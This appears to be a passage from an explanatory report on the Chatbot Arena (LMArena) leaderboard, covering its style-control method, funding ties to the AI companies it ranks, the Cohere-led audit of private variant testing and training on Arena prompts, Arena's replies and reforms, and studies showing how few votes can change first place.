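The team later extended the method to tone after noticing that newer models wrote more emotionally. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds the number of emojis and a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Arena warns that the analysis is observational, so other factors could still influence the results. For example, positive answers might also tend to be better.

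The same problem affects length. A thorough answer is often longer because it contains more useful information, so adjusting for length may take away some of the credit it deserves. Angelopoulos acknowledged that the method isolates the effect of style only under conditions the team cannot always check.

Style control also can't recover information that voters never had. A vote from someone who misses a false date in a confident answer counts the same as a vote from someone who checked it. Wu and Aji tested this outside the Arena in *Style Over Substance*, using deliberately flawed answers. Their judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Arena now says it measures factuality as well as preference, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

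### Working for the companies it ranks

Angelopoulos and Chiang have defended working closely with AI companies. Chiang told Latent Space that developers struggle to evaluate their own models and that the Arena wanted to help them. When the interviewers asked about companies that test five versions and release the best, Angelopoulos agreed that this overstates the winner's score. He called the effect small for five versions and said new votes after the release would remove it.

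He also suggested correcting for a company testing five models by calculating their confidence intervals at the 99% level instead of 95%, which would make the intervals about 30% wider. The size of the effect depends on the number of votes. With five identical versions and 1,000 votes each, the best would score about 13 points too high on average. For comparison, Grok 3's lead at launch was 17 points.

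In the same interview, Angelopoulos said of the team, "We're not like trying to make a buck". The Arena was still an academic project then, but it had ties to companies it ranked. The LMSYS paper thanks Google and Microsoft, among others, for support, and notes that Meta was paying for Zheng's doctoral fellowship.

Arena's financial ties to AI developers are now much larger. It began selling detailed evaluations to them and to other businesses in September 2025. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that annualized revenue from these sales had reached $100 million by June 2026, more than three times the December figure. Arena's chief executive acknowledged that customers pay for what they use and that the revenue is not recurring. The company therefore has to keep winning orders from developers whose models it ranks.

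In March 2026, TechCrunch (2026) asked Angelopoulos and Chiang about Arena's independence, noting that some of the companies it ranked were also its backers. They answered with the phrase "structural neutrality", which suggests that the site's design, and not just its staff's good faith, should keep the ranking fair. When critics alleged that an unstated policy gave some developers preferential testing before release, LMArena replied that its testing policy was public.

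Parts of the design support the founders' claims. Voters don't know which models they are judging, and anyone can read Arena's ranking code. But Arena decides how often each model appears in battles and how many private variants a developer may test, and its customers have a stake in both decisions.

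## Whether companies gamed the ranking: the critics' case, the evidence and the replies

In the months before it released Llama 4, Meta appears to have tested 27 unreleased models on Chatbot Arena, and the rules let it keep their scores private. Critics see testing on this scale as a way to game the ranking, while Arena says it helps find the best model. The evidence shows that choosing among many variants raises a model's score, and that part of the gain is luck. It is much less clear whether the rest of the gain comes with a loss of quality.

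### The critics' argument

A year before the dispute, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2024) wrote in *ChatBotArena* that a high rank was good publicity, but that developers learned little from it about how to improve a model. He thought the ranking suited companies that depend on holding people's attention, most clearly Meta, and that companies selling mainly to businesses had little reason to care about it. People had accused Meta of "style doping", or giving Llama a personality that voters would like. Lambert found the accusation funny, because he thought style already mattered more to voters than the real differences between leading models.

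The anonymous "gpt2-chatbot" made Lambert worry that big AI labs could "manipulate goodhearted academics". He also reported that LMSYS benefited, which partly answers his concern. LMSYS had told him that the excitement brought in five to ten times the usual number of votes, and a shortage of votes was the site's main constraint. Secret previews therefore gave the companies publicity and gave LMSYS votes, so neither had much reason to stop them.

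Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, focused on the lack of disclosure about the variants companies tested. He had known that companies previewed models on the site, but the number of variants surprised him. Arena first replied publicly that it published only the released model's score. This disappointed Willison because a company could still test dozens of models and release whichever scored highest. He wanted a footnote beside the top model listing how many variants its developer had tested and all their scores. He would trust the result more if the whole family had scored well than if one variant had stood out.

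Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quoted, suggested adding OpenRouter's ranking. OpenRouter lets developers switch easily between companies' models and publishes how much text each model processes. Karpathy argued that these developers have real work to do and run their own tests, so their choices would be hard to game. He did not think OpenRouter had enough users or enough variety yet.

The two rankings could differ widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led OpenRouter's monthly list with 1.21 trillion tokens when it ranked 20th on the Arena. But usage also depends on price, and Willison warned that one very large customer could change the order by switching models. OpenRouter's list is better evidence of which models developers find worth paying for than of which model gives the best answers.

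### The audit and its authors

The most detailed evidence comes from Singh and colleagues, who examined 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. Eight of the 13 authors worked for the AI developer Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs, and Cohere's models compete on the Arena. Singh and colleagues disclose this and explain that the study grew out of Cohere's complaint that its Aya Expanse model was appearing in too few battles. Cohere asked the organisers about it in November 2024 and learned that some companies were testing several variants privately.

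Cohere stood to gain if its rivals' rankings looked unreliable, which is a good reason to check the paper's interpretations against Arena's replies. But Arena was responding to an earlier draft, and some of its objections no longer apply to the revised paper.

To find private variants, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 variants to Meta and ten to Google, and found none from academic labs. They also found 16 Meta variants on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images, bringing Meta's total to 43. The method can misidentify models; some of LMArena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. The researchers published the code names so that companies could correct mistakes.

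Arena did not dispute Meta's total in its reply. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that larger labs tested more because they built more models. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But Cohere began private testing only after its inquiry, and it entered some of those models as part of the audit. Cohere's total therefore doesn't show that every developer knew about the option.

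The two sides also disagree about whether the policy was "unstated". In its defence, Arena cites the March 2024 rules, which cover private testing but do not mention the freedom to test many variants at once. Arena promised in the same reply to add this to the rules. The audit does not show that Arena turned anyone away.

### How much a company gains by picking the best variant

Singh and colleagues simulated a company that tests 20 variants and keeps the highest scorer. Its best score was about 50 points higher than it could expect from a single test. In the draft of their paper, the gain was about 100 points, and that figure still appears for ten variants in a summary box in the revised version.

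Arena's technical response, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that the draft drew random scores around an average instead of simulating votes. The size of the gain depended on how widely the draft spread those scores. The revised version simulates battles and fits the Bradley-Terry model, but it still has to assume how much the variants differ. For the best of 20 variants to gain 50 points, the measured scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points.

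Arena ran a simulation with identical models and found a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. It said new votes would reduce that gain to zero. The audit's result differs mainly because it included real differences between variants as well as luck.

Suppose a company tests 50 variants and each receives 3,000 votes. For evenly matched models, a score's standard error (the typical size of its random error) is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or about 6 points here. The highest of 50 random draws from a bell curve is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean.

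| Illustration: best of 50 variants | Average gain when tested | Part that fresh votes remove | Part that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variants equally strong | 14 points | 14 points | 0 |
| True scores have a standard deviation of 20 points | 47 points | 4 points | 43 points |

In the top row, the whole gain comes from luck, and the result is close to Arena's. In the bottom row, real differences and random error together give the measured scores a standard deviation of about 21 points, and the gain is 2.25 times that, or about 47 points. Singh and colleagues give higher figures for similar cases, about 18 and 56 points, using an approximation that overstates the gain for 50 variants.

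New votes also take time to correct the error caused by luck. A score published on launch day from test votes alone contains the full 14-point error. If those test votes stay in the calculation, 3,000 new votes only halve it.

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. In March 2025 they entered two copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena complained that the draft left out the confidence intervals, which overlap. The revised paper includes them, at roughly ±21 points each. A 17-point gap could easily be chance, so Arena is right that the scores are no evidence of a difference in quality, but a company allowed to choose between them would publish the higher one.

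Singh and colleagues also compared two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both strong candidates for release according to Cohere's internal tests. The two versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Their intervals also overlap slightly, although the 38-point gap is a little more than chance would usually produce between equal models. Singh and colleagues describe these as the extreme ends of the scores, so the usual difference may be smaller. Both simulations depend on how much companies' variants typically differ, and two models are too few to establish that.

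The lasting part of the gain reflects real voter preference, so the remaining dispute is whether that preference is a good measure of quality. Arena says in its technical response that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". It goes further in its main reply, claiming that any sizeable gain must come from substantial improvements to the model.

Singh and colleagues argue that near the end of development, a company often has several candidates that are about equally good overall but have different strengths. If it releases the one that does best on the Arena, it may be choosing answers that voters like over ability elsewhere. The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked second and 32nd, show that tuning can have a large effect on votes. But neither side compared the winning variants with the rejected ones on other tests, so the size of any loss in ability is unknown.

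### Training on the Arena's questions

Private variants also bring a company more of the Arena's prompts, some of which are repeated. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting close matches. A company with a large sample of one month's prompts would therefore have an advantage on the next month's.

To estimate the advantage, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of training data that came from Arena battles. They tested the copies on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from Arena users. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the copies' answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also tested general knowledge with MMLU.

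| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score stayed flat or fell slightly, which is what one would expect from Goodhart's law if a model were trained for the ranking. The paper's abstract gives the increase as a relative gain of up to 112%.

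Arena objects that no human voted in this experiment, so it doesn't show that Arena data would raise a model's Arena score by a similar amount. Singh and colleagues chose Arena-Hard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's human rankings. But that correlation may not hold for models trained on this kind of prompt. For example, GPT-4o may have given higher scores to a style that the models picked up from the Arena data and that people would care about less.

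The flat MMLU score also doesn't prove that the gain on Arena-Hard was worthless, because a model can become much better at following instructions or explaining things without learning more facts. A wider set of tests would have shown more clearly what the models gained and lost.

The experiment makes it plausible that training on Arena data helps a model on prompts like the Arena's, but it does not show that any company did this. Singh and colleagues think this is likely because companies care so much about the ranking, but they offer no direct evidence.

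### Which models appear, and which disappear

A company also receives more data if its models appear in more battles. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Individual models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI exceeded about 3%. These peaks come from small samples. OpenAI's was 34 out of 100 battles on the day after it released GPT-4.5.

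Arena objected that the draft put open models' share of battles at only 8.8%, when the true share was 40.9%. The revised paper counts fully open-source models separately from those that only share their weights. Together they account for 38.6% of battles, which mostly resolves the disagreement. Arena agrees that it shows the best models more often and says this gives users a better experience. Reweighting can correct the scores for uneven sampling, but companies whose models appear more often still collect more prompts.

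Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. This happened to 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones. The lack of announcements seems a stronger complaint than the gap between the two groups, which is real but modest.

### What Arena changed

Arena carried out the three reforms it promised in its reply, but its policy no longer includes another pledge that appeared in the mid-2025 version.

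| Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Say openly that every company may test several variants | Arena added this to its policy in 2025 |
| Show which models it has retired | Arena has kept a public list since June 2025 |
| Mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes arrive, if a company tested more than ten models at once | Arena introduced a "preliminary" label in September 2025 |
| Share all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025 | The current policy promises only "a fraction" of the data |

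Arena applies the label more widely than it had promised. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the label applies even if the company tested only one model. But Arena no longer says how many fresh votes it requires before removing the label.

In July 2025, Arena also improved its reweighting of votes, which widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. That same month, it strengthened its filter for repeated prompts, which limits the number of votes kept on the most common ones and removes about 10% of all votes. This should reduce the benefit of preparing for recurring questions, though the filter doesn't catch new questions that resemble old ones.

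Arena did not adopt the two changes that Singh and colleagues considered most important for preventing selection, which were publishing every variant's score and limiting the number of variants each company could test at a time, perhaps to three. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, reserves at least 20% of battles for pairs of public models, so private variants could appear in up to 80%.

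LMArena says it publishes scores only for public models so that people can try the models and check the results. That is a good reason to keep private variants off the leaderboard, but a weaker one for withholding the number of variants, since Arena could add Willison's footnote without ranking any of them. Readers can currently see that a score is preliminary, but not whether the model was the best of two variants or of 50.

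### How few votes can decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing two of 57,477 Arena votes moved first place from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the version that had ranked second lost to a model ranked below 40th.

Huang and colleagues searched for the most influential votes, so the result does not mean that losing any two votes would change the leader. The two versions of GPT-4 were also nearly tied. The researchers found a similar sensitivity in basketball, where removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team. On MT-bench, a smaller test with carefully designed questions and expert judges, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%, to change the leader. They suggest that better questions and more careful judging could make the Arena's ranking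 more stable.

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) also found that changes involving fewer than 1% of votes could be enough to replace the top model on the Arena and other major AI leaderboards. Moving one model so far ahead of another that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped took about 13 times as many changes, on average, as just reversing their order.
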